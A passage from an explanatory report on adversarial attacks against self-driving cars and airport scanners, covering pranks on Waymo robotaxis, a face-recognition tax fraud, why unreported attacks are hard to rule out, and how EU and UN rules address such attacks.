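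The nearest thing to an appearing attack was a prank with a T-shirt. Vezess' *Így lehet nagyon csúnyán átverni az önvezető autókat* (2024), an article on a Hungarian motoring site, describes an influencer who stood by a road in Los Angeles wearing a shirt printed with a stop sign to fool passing Waymos. The site took the video as proof that the cars weren't ready for false signs. One clip isn't enough to separate the effect of the shirt from the effect of a person standing by the road, and the shirt showed an ordinary sign rather than a calculated pattern. Gilmer and colleagues had already mentioned such shirts in 2018 as something self-driving cars would have to handle.

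Self-driving cars also make driving errors when nobody is attacking them. Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, 13 Waymo robotaxis reportedly drove into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, some at freeway speed. Waymo later recalled 3,871 driving systems, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547*.

Criminals have, however, deceived face checks for gain. Border police have found morphed passport photos, and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists a fraud of more than $77 million against a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system. MITRE calls this an adversarial attack, but its case study describes people who bought photographs of faces, turned them into videos and fed these to the system through modified phones. Because the videos replaced the camera's picture, the criminals didn't need to calculate a pattern that would still work when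 photographed.

### Why missing reports are weak evidence

A successful attack on a car may look like an ordinary mistake. If an adversarial pattern on a stop sign makes a car run it, investigators will find the pattern only if they examine the sign and know what to look for. A scanner that misses a knife raises no alarm and may leave no record of anything unusual.

Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Suppose nobody has identified a calculated attack in that distance. If people would recognise every such attack, the true rate is probably below one per 90 million miles, at 95% confidence. If they would recognise only one in a hundred, the rate could be as high as one per 900,000 miles, which is more than four attacks a week at Waymo's current 4 million miles a week.

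Companies may also keep incidents to themselves. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018* cites police reports in which Waymo's test drivers asked not to pursue charges or the company refused to hand over footage. Waymo denied that it was trying to avoid bad publicity. Airports have even more reason to keep quiet about a weakness in their screening. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers and published reports, and by March 2026 it contained only 1,366 incidents across all uses of AI, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

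The past may also be a poor guide to future attacks. In 2017, an article in MIT Technology Review noted that nobody had reported hostile hackers targeting self-driving vehicles, and compared this to the early days of online shopping, before criminals began to target it. The article suggested that drivers who lost their work to robotaxis might one day attack them, perhaps with laser pointers. The Denver man's motive is unknown, but Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that his car belonged to a company that leases vehicles to Lyft drivers.

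The pranks are better evidence than the lack of reports, because they show that people who had a motive to stop robotaxis and easy access to them chose cones and eggs. They are weaker evidence about someone who wants to cause a crash without getting caught, or to get a weapon through a checkpoint.

### What approval bodies require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers adversarial examples by name. It requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake." An amending law postponed this requirement. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built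 into regulated products.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or airport scanners from either date. As adopted in 2024, the Act leaves vehicle approval and aviation security to their own laws. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems also excludes those whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

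The main international rule on car cybersecurity is UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer must assess the cybersecurity risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them and test the protections before approval. It must also report detected attacks to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation lists interference with sensors as a threat but doesn't prescribe a test with altered signs or misleading objects. How much a manufacturer tests for such attacks therefore depends largely on its own risk assessment, which outsiders normally can't read. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity.

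Even less is public about airport equipment. The EU sets its detailed detection requirements in an unpublished decision, and the US Transportation Security Administration classifies its detection standards for explosives. Public documents show who tests and approves scanners, but not whether the testers pack bags with objects designed to confuse the software. This secrecy makes it harder for smugglers to prepare, but it also keeps independent researchers from finding gaps in the tests unless they can get hold of a machine, as the Secure 1000 team did.
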